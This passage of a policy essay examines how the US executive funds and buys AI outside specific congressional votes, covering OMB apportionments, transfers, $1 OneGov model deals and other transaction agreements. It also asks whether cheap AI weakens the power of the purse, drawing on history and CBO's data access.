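These figures can't be added together, because one apportionment may appear in several rows. They also count versions of a file, so a restriction that OMB repeats in every revision counts each time. Of the Education Department's 36 apportionments with spend plans, 15 are for one account, which pays for running student aid. The counts show that OMB now uses these methods routinely, but not how much money it withheld or whether it did so unlawfully. Protect Democracy itself cautions in *Flagging anomalous apportionments* (2026)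 that such entries may not break the law on their own.

The policy footnotes raise a different problem from withholding. An official who ignores a presidential order can normally expect trouble from superiors, but once OMB writes the order into a binding footnote, the official may face administrative or criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, a law against overspending. Protect Democracy reports that a federal court struck down one of these footnotes in 2026.

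### What AI adds

Because the law requires machine-readable files, a program can compare every version of every account and pick out the lines that changed. Protect Democracy already flags suspicious entries automatically. It warns that its algorithms may make mistakes, particularly when OMB uses new wording. A language model should handle new wording better, since it could detect a footnote that freezes a programme without using any of the usual phrases.

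The amount of reading is smaller than it sounds. At ten minutes each, the 2,245 apportionments from spring and summer 2025 would take one person about 374 hours, or a little over nine weeks. A committee could manage that without AI. Comparing each one with the appropriation, the committee's instructions, earlier versions and actual spending would take far longer, and this is where AI would save the most work. (Whether legislatures can get good tools of their own is a separate question.)

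Software could also check for missing files. OMB has 30 days after an appropriations act to apportion the money, so a program could list every account that has passed the deadline without an apportionment. People often overlook this kind of delay because it produces no document.

A program can't find an instruction that OMB gave by telephone or a spend plan that it never posted. An apportionment also doesn't show whether an agency is stalling after OMB has released the money. The housing department's allegedly late invitations for counselling grants would have appeared in the department's own notices and spending records. During the 144 days when the database was down, software would have had no new files to read. An outside archive now keeps copies of the 2026 files, which protects them from another removal, but it can't supply new files.

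AI may help OMB at least as much. A rule that agencies must list their planned grants and explain how each fits the president's priorities produces a lot of text, and OMB's staff have limited time to read it. A model could check every plan against those priorities and draft the footnotes. This would be a practical form of the central control Rozenshtein described. Nothing in the published files shows that OMB works this way, but a posted footnote would look the same whether a person or a model had drafted it.

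### Guardrails in the 2027 spending bills

The posting rule began as one part of a broader reform bill, the Protecting Our Democracy Act, and became law as part of a spending package. Members who want further guardrails could use the 2027 funding bills in the same way. The experience of the past two years suggests four:

- OMB could have to publish every plan that affects when an agency may spend, including hiring plans like the border agency's, and state whether it has approved them.
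- The law could forbid OMB to use footnotes to enforce policies that Congress hasn't enacted.
- Money on unallocated lines could become available automatically a few months before it expires.
- If OMB missed the 30-day deadline, the agency could receive an equal share of its money each quarter until OMB acted.

The executive would probably object to the first for the reasons Vought gave in 2025. The courts have so far given those arguments little weight where a plan is binding, but they might treat an unfinished hiring plan differently because it really is a draft.

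A better objection to automatic release is that apportionment exists to stop agencies from running out of money early, and some programmes need most of their funds in one season. Equal quarterly shares could leave a firefighting programme with too little money in summer and too much in winter. Congress could exempt such programmes, but OMB would then have a reason to describe many others as seasonal.

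Opponents of a ban on policy footnotes would argue that the president is entitled to direct how agencies use the discretion Congress gives them. That is true of many grant decisions, and the president could still issue such orders under the ban. The ban would only remove the threat of Antideficiency Act penalties for officials who didn't follow them.

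## How can an executive pay for AI without a specific vote?

Congress usually votes money for broad purposes, so an agency can often pay for an AI system that no member has heard of. Apportionments show when an agency gets its money, but rarely whether it will spend the money on AI. The main ways to pay for AI without a specific vote differ in how much spending they allow and how much Congress learns about it.

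| Route | Legal basis | Limit | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum appropriation | The yearly spending act | The size of the account | Whatever the agency puts in its budget request |
| Transfer between accounts | Permission in a statute | $8 billion for the Defense Department in fiscal year 2025, and often 5% of an account elsewhere | Notice to committees |
| Reprogramming within an account | The agency's general discretion, which spending acts restrict | Usually no overall limit | Advance notice above a threshold, often between $500,000 and $5 million at civilian agencies and recently about $15 million at Defense |
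| Working capital fund | The statute that created the fund | What customer agencies can pay | Yearly budget documents |
| Technology Modernization Fund | A 2017 law | What Congress has put in, including $1 billion in 2021 | A public list of projects, and a GAO review every two years |
| 2025 reconciliation act | The tax and spending law of July 2025 | About $1.7 billion for AI | The purposes written into the act |

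### Lump sums

A lump-sum appropriation is a single amount for a broad purpose, such as running a department's hospitals. The agency may spend the money on anything reasonably necessary for that purpose unless a law forbids it. Committees often write reports explaining what they expect the agency to buy, but those reports don't bind the agency.

Courts rarely interfere with how an executive spends money that the legislature has not earmarked. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a programme for disabled children and moved its resources elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review that choice because Congress had never named the programme in the appropriation. Courts would probably also refuse to review a benefits agency's decision to buy a chatbot instead of hiring caseworkers.

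Agencies sometimes buy AI without asking for it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs ordered medical software with AI features from a standing government catalogue, although it had not set out a specific AI requirement. Because the department had not planned to buy AI, Congress could hardly have voted on it.

### Moving money after the vote

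A transfer moves money from one account to another, for example from salaries to equipment. Reprogramming moves money between activities within one account. The Defense Department does a lot of both. GAO's *Southern Border Security* (2026) found that the department paid for border operations partly by realigning $1.74 billion of its 2025 money and partly by transferring $608 million from or through its counter-drug funds.

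Suppose the US Department of Defense wants another $12 million for software that picks out vehicles in drone video. It could probably take the money from another project in the same research account without asking Congress first. If it wanted $40 million, it would normally seek the defence committees' approval, though this is mostly a custom. In 2019 the department moved $1 billion towards a border wall over the objections of the Democrats who chaired the House committees. A committee that the department ignores can cut its budget or its transfer authority the following year, but it can't easily stop money that has already moved.

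### Central funds

A working capital fund is an account that one part of the government uses to sell services to other parts, with the fees covering its costs. The fund can usually keep its income from one year to the next, so it seldom needs a new appropriation.

USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models, has a similar fee-for-service design. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, provided it free until September 2026, when GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Such fees are hard for Congress to follow because each appropriations subcommittee sees only the charges to the agencies it funds, and a dozen small charges may attract no attention even if together they pay for a large system.

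Congress can more easily see what the Technology Modernization Fund pays for. Agencies apply to a board of federal technology officials, which pays out in stages and can require repayment. In 2024 it awarded the State Department about $13 million to spread generative AI among its diplomats. Congress votes for the fund, and the board picks the projects and has to publish its choices. The law also barred the fund from starting new projects after December 12, 2025 unless Congress extended it, which gave members a deadline for deciding whether to keep it.

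### Money that lasts until 2029

By contrast, Congress voted for AI by name in the reconciliation act of July 2025. GAO counts about $1.7 billion for AI in the act. One item provides $250 million to expand AI work at Cyber Command, the military's computer-warfare headquarters.

Much of the act's money, including the Defense Department's, lasts until September 2029, so Cyber Command doesn't have to return to the appropriations committees each year and explain how it spent the last instalment. A Congress elected in 2026 or 2028 can still hold hearings on the money or cancel what remains, but cancelling it takes a new law, which the president can veto. OMB still has to apportion the money and publish the apportionment files, so members can at least see when OMB releases it.

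### Contracts outside the ordinary rules

An agency that has money for AI still needs a way to buy it. Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing, audits and ownership of data. The Defense Department can avoid it by using an "other transaction" agreement, a contract whose terms the two sides negotiate from scratch. The department still has to pay for the agreement from an appropriation.

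Congress first allowed other transaction agreements in 1989, for research, and later extended them to prototypes and production. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Defense Department committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. A prototype agreement has to meet one of four conditions, such as significant participation by a company that doesn't normally do defence work. That condition is broad enough to include Microsoft. If the department awarded the prototype competitively and it succeeds, the same company can get the production contract without further competition.

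In March 2025 the defense secretary made other transaction agreements the default for much of the department's software. But GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026) found that the department's use of them for information technology stayed steady over those three years.

In July 2025 the department used them for advanced AI, signing agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, for a combined maximum of $800 million. The amount committed can fall well below the ceiling. The Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

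The department announced the four AI awards publicly, but it probably didn't have to notify Congress of them individually. The law at the time required notice to the defence committees about a prototype agreement only if that agreement alone might cost more than $500 million. Each of the four was for $200 million, so none exceeded the threshold, although their combined value of $800 million did.

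A 2018 law requires a yearly report to Congress on all prototype agreements. GAO checked part of the report for fiscal year 2023, which listed 48 ordinary production contracts that had followed from prototypes. Only seven were ordinary contracts, and most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials blamed a missing field in the form they had sent out, and have since restored the field.

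The reports can also fail to show who does the work. About half the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies that a management organisation runs for the government. The federal contract database lists $15.5 billion under one such organisation, which passed most of it on to others. In 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked for 2023 and 2024, the database named the management organisation as the company doing the work.

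These agreements attract companies that are unwilling to set up special accounting systems for the government, and Space Force officials told GAO that one had saved them two or three months in choosing suppliers. But the department seems to regard them as riskier for large purchases. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes GAO examined planned to switch to ordinary contracts before production, partly to see more of what their contractors were spending.

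### AI for a dollar or less

In August 2025 GSA began offering agencies leading AI models for $1 or less through a bulk-buying programme called OneGov. GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported the first of these deals. Anthropic then offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, according to separate GSA announcements (2025). xAI offered the lowest price, 42 cents for Grok, GSA announced.

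By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. No appropriations committee had to approve the orders, because any agency could pay the one-dollar price from its existing budget.

The cheap deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to end in September 2026. The new deals for ChatGPT and Claude charge by the token, a small unit of text that companies use to measure how much a model reads and writes.

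| Model | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half price per token until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | A one-month extension, then 40% off the price per token |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | An extension to November 15, 2026, then another |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | The original deal runs until March 2027 |

FedScoop reported the new OpenAI terms in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, and Wilkinson (2026) reported the Anthropic terms in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Will (2026) covered Google's latest extension in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

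Charging by use makes the bill hard to predict. Wilkinson cites an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warned that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $30 of tokens a month at list price. With a 50% discount, the agency pays $1.8 million a year. If a tenth of them start running AI agents that use twenty times as much, the bill rises to about $5.2 million. Because of this risk, GSA advises agencies to set usage limits. An agency also needs a firm cap because officials who let the bill exceed the money available would break the Antideficiency Act.

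Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, warned in March 2026 that a nominal price makes a purchase look low-risk while the real costs come later. By then, staff have built their work around the tool and the agency has little bargaining power. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Federal procurement rules also warn against this pricing tactic, under the name "buying-in".

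Her prediction has come only partly true so far. The suppliers raised prices sharply, but from almost nothing to a discounted rate, and they require no minimum purchase. Several rivals sell similar models, which makes it harder for any one of them to overcharge. GSA credits its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings. That figure depends on what agencies would have paid otherwise, and many would presumably have bought much less at full price.

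Agencies came to depend on AI during a year when introductory prices kept its cost close to zero, so congressional committees had no significant expense to question. The committees will see the real cost only once cutting it would mean taking a familiar tool away from thousands of employees.

### Do the rules on free services and gifts apply?

The Antideficiency Act has long forbidden federal officials to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress adopted the rule because agencies that had run out of money used to let people work unpaid, and those people then asked Congress to pay them. The rule therefore targets services that may lead to a later claim. An agency can normally accept free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to ask for payment.

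A OneGov deal is even further from what the Act forbids, because it is a contract with a price, so the supplier can't later demand the full value of what it sold for a dollar. An agency's position would be weaker if it kept using a model after its agreement expired, with nothing in writing about who would pay.

A separate rule against augmentation stops agencies from adding outside resources to their appropriations unless a statute allows it. The rule is meant to protect Congress's power of the purse, since an agency with generous donors would need Congress less. Agencies also need a statute's permission to accept gifts. But lawyers would probably not call it a gift when a company cuts its price to win future business, because that is a commercial bargain. In 2004, GAO took a similar view of brokers who found offices for GSA without charging it and earned their commissions from landlords.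 GAO found neither an illegal voluntary service nor an improper augmentation.

The near-free deals are therefore probably lawful. They still fit poorly with the purpose of the augmentation rule, because for a year private companies paid most of the cost of greatly expanding what the executive could do. Congress could address this by requiring agencies to report the normal commercial price of any AI they get for a nominal fee.

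### The case for flexibility

A budget with a separate line for each AI system would work badly because, by the time an agency gets the money, a better model has usually replaced the one it asked for. A GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two search engines that Google overtook.

Ordinary contracts add to the delay. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said these contracts can take two years to award, and at that pace the department was no longer buying innovation. Army officials said the usual plan of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't suit AI, which needs constant changes.

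Buying AI quickly can also leave an agency with less control over its suppliers. FEMA was in a hurry to buy an AI tool that helps towns plan for disasters, so it used an existing contract. Under that contract, it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the sale. Officials on Project Maven said the Defense Department first funded it without clear written requirements. They then found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries.

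### What is left to enforce

The legal objection to broad grants is that they leave nothing definite to enforce. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026), courts have mostly stayed out of spending disputes and accepted very wide delegations because they expected Congress to police the executive itself. An agency that misused a lump sum one year would face cuts or new restrictions the next, so its lawyers and budget officers had good reason to respect what the committees wanted.

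Much of this reasoning fails for the newer ways of paying for AI. When money lasts until 2029, the executive doesn't have to return to Congress for it each year, and a one-dollar contract gives a committee almost nothing to cut. An administration willing to ignore the committees also has less reason to respect wishes they never wrote into law. Bagenstos thinks the fights over impoundment may push courts to intervene more. That would help mainly where a statute is specific, and a lump sum for "operations and support" specifies very little about AI.

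Congress can keep the flexibility of lump-sum funding and still add conditions. A spending act could let an agency buy any model from a lump sum, but forbid it to use the money for high-impact AI it hasn't tested. The condition would still apply if the agency changed models, and GAO could check whether the agency had met it.

### Does anyone know the total?

In 2026, GAO examined GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce. Officials at all five said they found it hard to understand what AI costs. They were unsure how suppliers set prices, and Army officials said buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the computing it will need for years afterwards.

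The Army refused one supplier's quote of about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle. The licenses would have cost more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles.

No law seems to require agencies to total their AI spending. GAO's summary of the 94 federal AI requirements lists inventories, strategies and policies, but no report on spending. Outsiders have therefore tried to estimate the total. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, under which agencies had committed $7.2 billion. If agencies used every option, the contracts could be worth $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department accounting for about 99% of that.

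The $7.2 billion figure is more useful, because much of the larger one may never be spent. Both are rough, because the search misses any contract whose description doesn't mention AI, such as one for maintenance software to which the supplier later adds a chatbot. It may also count the full value of a large contract in which AI is a small part. A contract that gives an entire department ChatGPT for a dollar adds only that dollar to the total.

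The Defense Department buys most of the AI and has the weakest accounts. It spends more than $1 trillion a year, according to GAO, and failed every full audit from 2018 to 2025. The reconciliation act gave it $200 million for automation and AI to speed up its audits.

Charging by the token could make AI spending easier to track, at least for chatbots. Under the one-dollar deals, no one could tell from an agency's bill how much its staff used the models. Every agency needs a record of its usage under the new terms to check what it owes, and Congress could have agencies add those amounts to their AI inventories.

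## Does control of money weaken when governing becomes cheap?

A committee has little to cut when an AI contract costs a dollar. If AI also makes the government's own work very cheap, refusing money may stop preventing that work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers accepted oversight by legislatures largely because they needed money that only a legislature could grant.
2. They needed much of it to pay people, above all soldiers and officials.
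3. AI may do much of those people's work for far less.
4. The executive could then pay for more of what it wants with money it already has.
5. A legislature that refuses money will therefore restrain it less.

If cheaper governing weakens the power over money, it weakens what James Madison called the "most complete and effectual weapon" a legislature could have. *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes* (2024) quotes this line from Federalist 58.

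### Why rulers put up with legislatures

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640. He made peace with France and Spain, kept no standing army and left most local administration to unpaid magistrates. His government was cheap enough to run on customs duties, fines and "ship money", a levy for the navy that he extended to inland counties without Parliament's consent. Then the Scots rebelled against his religious policy, and he couldn't pay for a war. Super (2026) points out in *The Power of the Purse I* that Charles called Parliament only because he desperately needed money and had no other constitutional way to get it. The Parliament that met in November 1640 abolished ship money and made him agree not to dissolve it without its consent.

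After the revolution of 1688, Parliament made sure the crown would keep needing it. The Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed taxation and a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Parliament then authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time and voted the army's money for similarly short periods. Parliament has met every year since. William III needed money for his war with France, and Parliament used that need to get information as well. From 1691 a commission of its members examined the crown's accounts.

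Research on rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people, offers a broader test. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took income that foreign companies had previously kept.

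*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, relies on this research but describes cases that complicate it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Resource money evidently doesn't determine how well a ruler treats people. Oman is a weaker counterexample on oversight, because its sultan didn't have to bargain with a strong legislature either.

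Norway is a better example. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and its parliament votes on how much oil money the government may spend. The essays also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. An established legislature therefore seems able to survive a change in the government's finances, at least if it controls the new money.

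### When refusing money stops an action

Refusing to fund an action is enough to stop it only if the action's yearly cost exceeds the money the executive can use without a new vote. That money includes lump sums, transfers and central funds.

Suppose an agency wants 10,000 officials to search tax, travel and bank records for possible offences. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion a year. If the agency has access to only $100 million, Congress can stop the project by refusing to fund the rest. If AI did the same work for 5% of the cost, the agency would need only $75 million and could go ahead without new funding.

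| Cost of AI, compared with an official | Cost of one official's work | Work that $75 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $150,000 | 500 officials' work |
| 20% | $30,000 | 2,500 officials' work |
| 5% | $7,500 | 10,000 officials' work |
| 1% | $1,500 | 50,000 officials' work |

Congress abruptly loses its power to block the project when its cost falls from $105 million (7% of the officials' cost) to $90 million (6%), although nobody has changed a law or moved any money.

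The calculation leaves out the people who would check the AI's work. Keeping 500 officials to do this would cost another $75 million, bringing the total to $150 million, which is again more than the agency could access. A law requiring human review would therefore also help preserve the power of the purse, at least while officials actually do the reviewing.

*F* can also grow. Super describes a Venezuelan oil account that only the president controls, and a $1.776 billion fund that the Justice Department announced in May 2026 as part of settling the president's own claims against the government. Super says the fund would pay the president's political allies. A president who could spend that much on anything could pay even the 10,000 human officials. Super argues that outside money like the oil revenue legally belongs in the Treasury, where Congress decides how to spend it.

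Congress has dealt before with labour that cost the government nothing. In 1879 Democrats in Congress tried to stop federal marshals from protecting polling places, and President Hayes vetoed their bills. *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026) recounts that Congress then withheld some of the marshals' fees. Many marshals kept working without pay and covered their own expenses, hoping Congress would reimburse them later. Some court orders went unenforced for lack of money, but withholding the fees didn't stop the work altogether. Congress banned voluntary services in 1884, but the ban doesn't cover software that costs almost nothing.

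### Who makes the argument about AI

The AI researchers closest to this argument mostly start from people or revenue rather than budgets. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence. It mainly warns that AI would obey orders that people might refuse, but it also predicts that AI labour will be cheap, citing a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. O'Keefe expects that a single AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies.

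Drago and Laine argue that once AI does most work, states will get their money from AI companies instead of workers and will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. *Position* (2026) also compares such states to oil states, and proposes that governments tax tokens before they lose interest in doing so.

This version of the argument applies more to voters than to legislatures. An oil-rich ruler can often collect and spend oil income without anyone's approval. A government still needs a law to tax AI companies and an appropriation to spend the proceeds. Shifting taxes from wages to AI would weaken voters' influence over both branches, but it wouldn't by itself let the president raise or spend money without Congress. Payments that a president negotiated directly with AI companies would be closer to oil money.

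Readers on LessWrong disputed the essays in *The Intelligence Curse*. One rejected the usual account of rentier states, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove much. Another thought that economic pressures work too slowly to matter much compared with coups, propaganda or lobbying by AI. In reply, Drago and Laine quoted research on Peru, whose government once earned so much from guano, bird droppings sold as fertiliser, that it abolished other taxes. They also argued that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role.

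Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, also partly disagrees. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve citizens whose labour has no economic value. But he expects the people who formally control the state to keep their power, and thinks society can respond to gradual problems as they emerge.

Congress's power over money is worth less if fewer executive actions need a vote on funding. Congress could tighten spending laws as the cost of governing falls. But the president can veto those changes, and the more he gained from cheap government, the more reason he would have to do so. Waiting to tighten the laws is safer for a legislature that can do it without the executive's consent.

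### What stays expensive

The best reason to doubt the argument is that governments spend most of their money on things AI doesn't make cheaper. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and its civilian staff account for only around a twentieth of that. Much of the rest goes on pensions, health care and interest. AI may reduce the cost of processing a pension claim, but it doesn't reduce the pension itself. A president who wants to raise benefits or subsidise farmers will still have to ask Congress for the money.

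Control of money gives Congress less bargaining power than the budget totals suggest. Permanent laws already fund Social Security, the public pension scheme, and several other large programmes without a yearly vote. AI could also greatly reduce the cost of searching records, watching people and choosing whom to investigate, which a legislature may especially want to be able to stop.

Congress can still withhold money for something else the president wants. Democrats did this in 1879 by attaching their election restrictions to money for the army. The tactic works as long as the president wants anything expensive, but members also have to risk interrupting services their own voters use.

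War is likely to remain expensive even if office work becomes cheap. The cost of war forced Charles to recall Parliament, but a modern president can start fighting before asking Congress for money. Super expects Congress to have little practical choice but to pay for military action it never authorised, including the war with Iran.

Computing power is another possible limit. Large AI models need data centres, which are costly and hard to hide, and only a few companies run the most advanced models. A committee could watch for unusually large contracts. But an agency that already pays for a general-purpose model can switch it from answering letters to searching bank records without signing a new contract. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses fixed the number of troops and their daily rations. A general who secretly doubled an army would have had to feed it, but an agency that doubles its use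 of a model may only get a larger bill under an existing contract.

AI may also cost more than the example assumes because it has so few suppliers. A company without serious rivals could charge nearly what the officials it replaced had cost, and so keep most of the saving. The discounts agencies got in 2025 and 2026 suggest this hasn't happened yet.

Parliaments depend less on control of money, because a majority can still dismiss a government that costs very little to run. Congress can remove a president only with a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so it loses more if control of money weakens.

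### Forbidding a purpose

Congress can also forbid the use of any funds for a stated purpose, and such a ban applies however little the action costs. *Public Functions and Private Resources* explains that even an unpaid official needs computers and paper, which require appropriations. It also argues that gifts become government resources once the president controls them, so the same limits apply.

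The article makes an exception for powers a president can exercise personally, such as pardons and vetoes. Congress can't block these by withholding money for supplies. Law enforcement and war are different because a president can't do much of either alone. A future administration might argue that AI lets a president do personally what used to take a department. That argument would be weak as long as the AI ran on government computers or used government data, because Congress controls both.

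Someone still has to detect violations of a ban and enforce it. The best-known test began in October 1984, when Congress passed a version of the Boland Amendment that barred intelligence agencies from supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. President Reagan wanted to help the Contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government.

His administration found a gap in the wording. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) records that the president's Intelligence Oversight Board decided the National Security Council was not an intelligence agency, so the ban didn't apply to its staff. Those staff raised money from foreign governments and private donors. Saudi Arabia alone gave $32 million, more than the $24 million Congress had last allowed. Officials passed on the proceeds of the Iranian arms sales through a nominally private organisation they controlled.

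The Contras' war was cheap enough for one friendly government to replace the money Congress refused to provide. If AI lowers the cost of other operations to tens of millions of dollars, a willing donor will be able to fund more of them. The congressional committees that investigated the Iran-Contra affair warned in 1987 that, if such funding were allowed, a president could use gifts to pay for armies and even domestic programmes that Congress had rejected.

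Congress found out late. When press reports in 1985 led members to ask about the council's role, National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane denied that his staff had broken the law. The ban had already expired by the time the attorney general announced the diversion in November 1986. A presidential commission then spent months on the case but couldn't account for $22.8 million from the arms sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Tower Commission Report* (1987). Lardner and Pincus of *The Washington Post* reported that a seven-year criminal investigation had concluded that officials "deliberately deceived the Congress and the public".

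Enforcement was weak too. Courts overturned the convictions of two central figures, Oliver North and John Poindexter, because testimony they had given Congress under immunity might have affected their trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned McFarlane and five others.

A more recent ban has worked better because the people it protects can enforce it. Since fiscal year 2015, Congress has forbidden the Justice Department to use its funds to stop certain states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. The department first claimed that the ban protected only state officials, but in 2016 an appeals court ruled that defendants could use it to fight their prosecutions. Defendants who complied with state law now have a strong reason to raise it, so Congress doesn't have to discover each violation itself.

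A ban on using AI to choose whom to prosecute could work in the same way, but only if defendants learned that AI had chosen them. A secret intelligence programme would be more like Iran-Contra, but would leave less evidence. The Contra operation needed weapons, aircraft and foreign bank accounts, and it began to be exposed after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane. An official who gives a forbidden task to a model the agency already uses might leave almost no financial trail. The main evidence would be the system log, which the executive holds.

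Congress could write a ban that reduces these problems. The ban could cover every agency, including White House staff, and apply to donated money and free computing. O'Keefe suggests penalties for suppliers that willfully help with forbidden uses, as well as for officials, so companies would have their own reason to refuse. Congress could also require agencies to keep the relevant logs and penalize deleting them, so investigators wouldn't have to rely on finding a payment.

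## Whose forecasts and statistics does a legislature rely on?

Before a legislature votes on a spending or tax bill, it needs an estimate of the bill's cost. For a long time, most legislatures had only the executive's estimate, which came from people with a stake in whether the bill passed. Many now also have an independent fiscal institution, a public body outside the government's control that produces budget forecasts or cost estimates. In the United States this is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in the same 1974 law that restricted impoundment. CBO serves every congressional committee and makes no policy recommendations, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Mission* (CBO, 2026).

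### How CBO costs a bill

CBO starts with a baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue if current laws stay the same. Its analysts then estimate what the bill would change, and the difference is the cost. (The staff of another congressional body, the Joint Committee on Taxation, estimate most tax changes.)

Suppose a bill raises the income limit for a student grant worth $4,000 a year. If 300,000 more students become eligible and two-thirds of them take the grant, the bill costs $800 million a year. If only half take it, the bill costs $600 million. Analysts need data on individual incomes to find out how many students are just above the old limit. They guess how many will apply from what happened after earlier changes to the limit.

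Ordinary estimates allow for this sort of behaviour but assume that the economy as a whole stays the same size. CBO drops that assumption for some major bills. The American Enterprise Institute post *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) gives the result for the tax and spending law of July 2025. Faster growth would reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, but higher interest rates would add $405 billion to the government's interest bill, so the wider economic effects raise the law's estimated cost.

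In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, CBO director Phillip Swagel told a House subcommittee that CBO almost always finishes its estimate before a bill reaches a floor vote. The agency is small, with 274 positions in March 2026, and it expected to shrink to about 268, partly because it had to spend more on security after someone broke into its email in 2025.

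### What CBO may demand from agencies

CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) explains that the 1974 law authorises CBO to obtain "information, data, estimates, and statistics" from executive agencies. For decades the law made an exception for material that an agency couldn't legally disclose, and agencies often wanted a written agreement before sharing anything sensitive. Swagel told the House Budget Committee that negotiating or renewing an agreement could take anywhere from a couple of weeks to more than a year.

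The CBO Data Sharing Act (Congress, 2024) removed the exception. It requires CBO to keep the data as confidential as the law requires the agency supplying it to. No later law can narrow CBO's access unless it expressly refers to this provision. A second law lets agencies give CBO personal records without each person's consent (Social Security Administration, *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act"*, 2024).

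Neither law specifies what happens if an agency refuses. GAO can eventually sue for records, but CBO has no similar procedure, so it has to complain to the committees and hope they apply pressure. President Biden signed the Data Sharing Act on the understanding that agencies could still negotiate agreements and protect "potentially privileged" information, and an agency that wants to stall can cite his *Statement from the President on H.R. 7032* (2024).

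CBO can also lose access to data without any agency refusing a request. For years the Education Department gave CBO the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In summer 2024 the department began getting borrowers' incomes directly from the IRS, so the figures became tax information. An older, stricter law governs tax information and doesn't give CBO access for this purpose. Swagel expected the change to significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid starting in spring 2026, and he asked Congress to amend the tax code.

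The department improved its own data, which made Congress's estimates worse, though nobody seems to have intended this. The same could easily happen when agencies connect their databases to feed an AI system, because combined data usually fall under the strictest rules that apply to any of their sources.

### Two versions of the 2027 budget

In April 2026 the president sent Congress a budget request that gave no totals for the deficit or the debt. CBO usually compares its deficit estimate with the administration's, but this time it said it could compare only spending other than interest. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, worked out the missing totals from supplementary tables.

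| | White House assumptions | CBO assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth to 2036 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Revenue in 2036 | $9.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| Deficit in 2036 | $1.3 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Federal debt in 2036, as a share of the economy | 94% | 121% |

The White House's and CBO's assumptions produce deficits about $7.1 trillion apart from 2026 to 2036, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget*. Most of the gap comes from their different growth forecasts. A White House (2026) table shows that deficits would rise by $4.3 trillion if growth were one percentage point lower every year. CBO's growth forecast is 1.2 points lower than the White House's, which by simple scaling accounts for about $5.2 trillion, or nearly three-quarters of the gap.

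The White House also expected the rate on ten-year government debt to fall to 3.3%, half a point below the CBO forecast it used for comparison. But CBO was more optimistic about spending other than interest, forecasting $3.2 trillion less over ten years than the administration did, including $1.5 trillion less on Medicare, the health scheme for older people.

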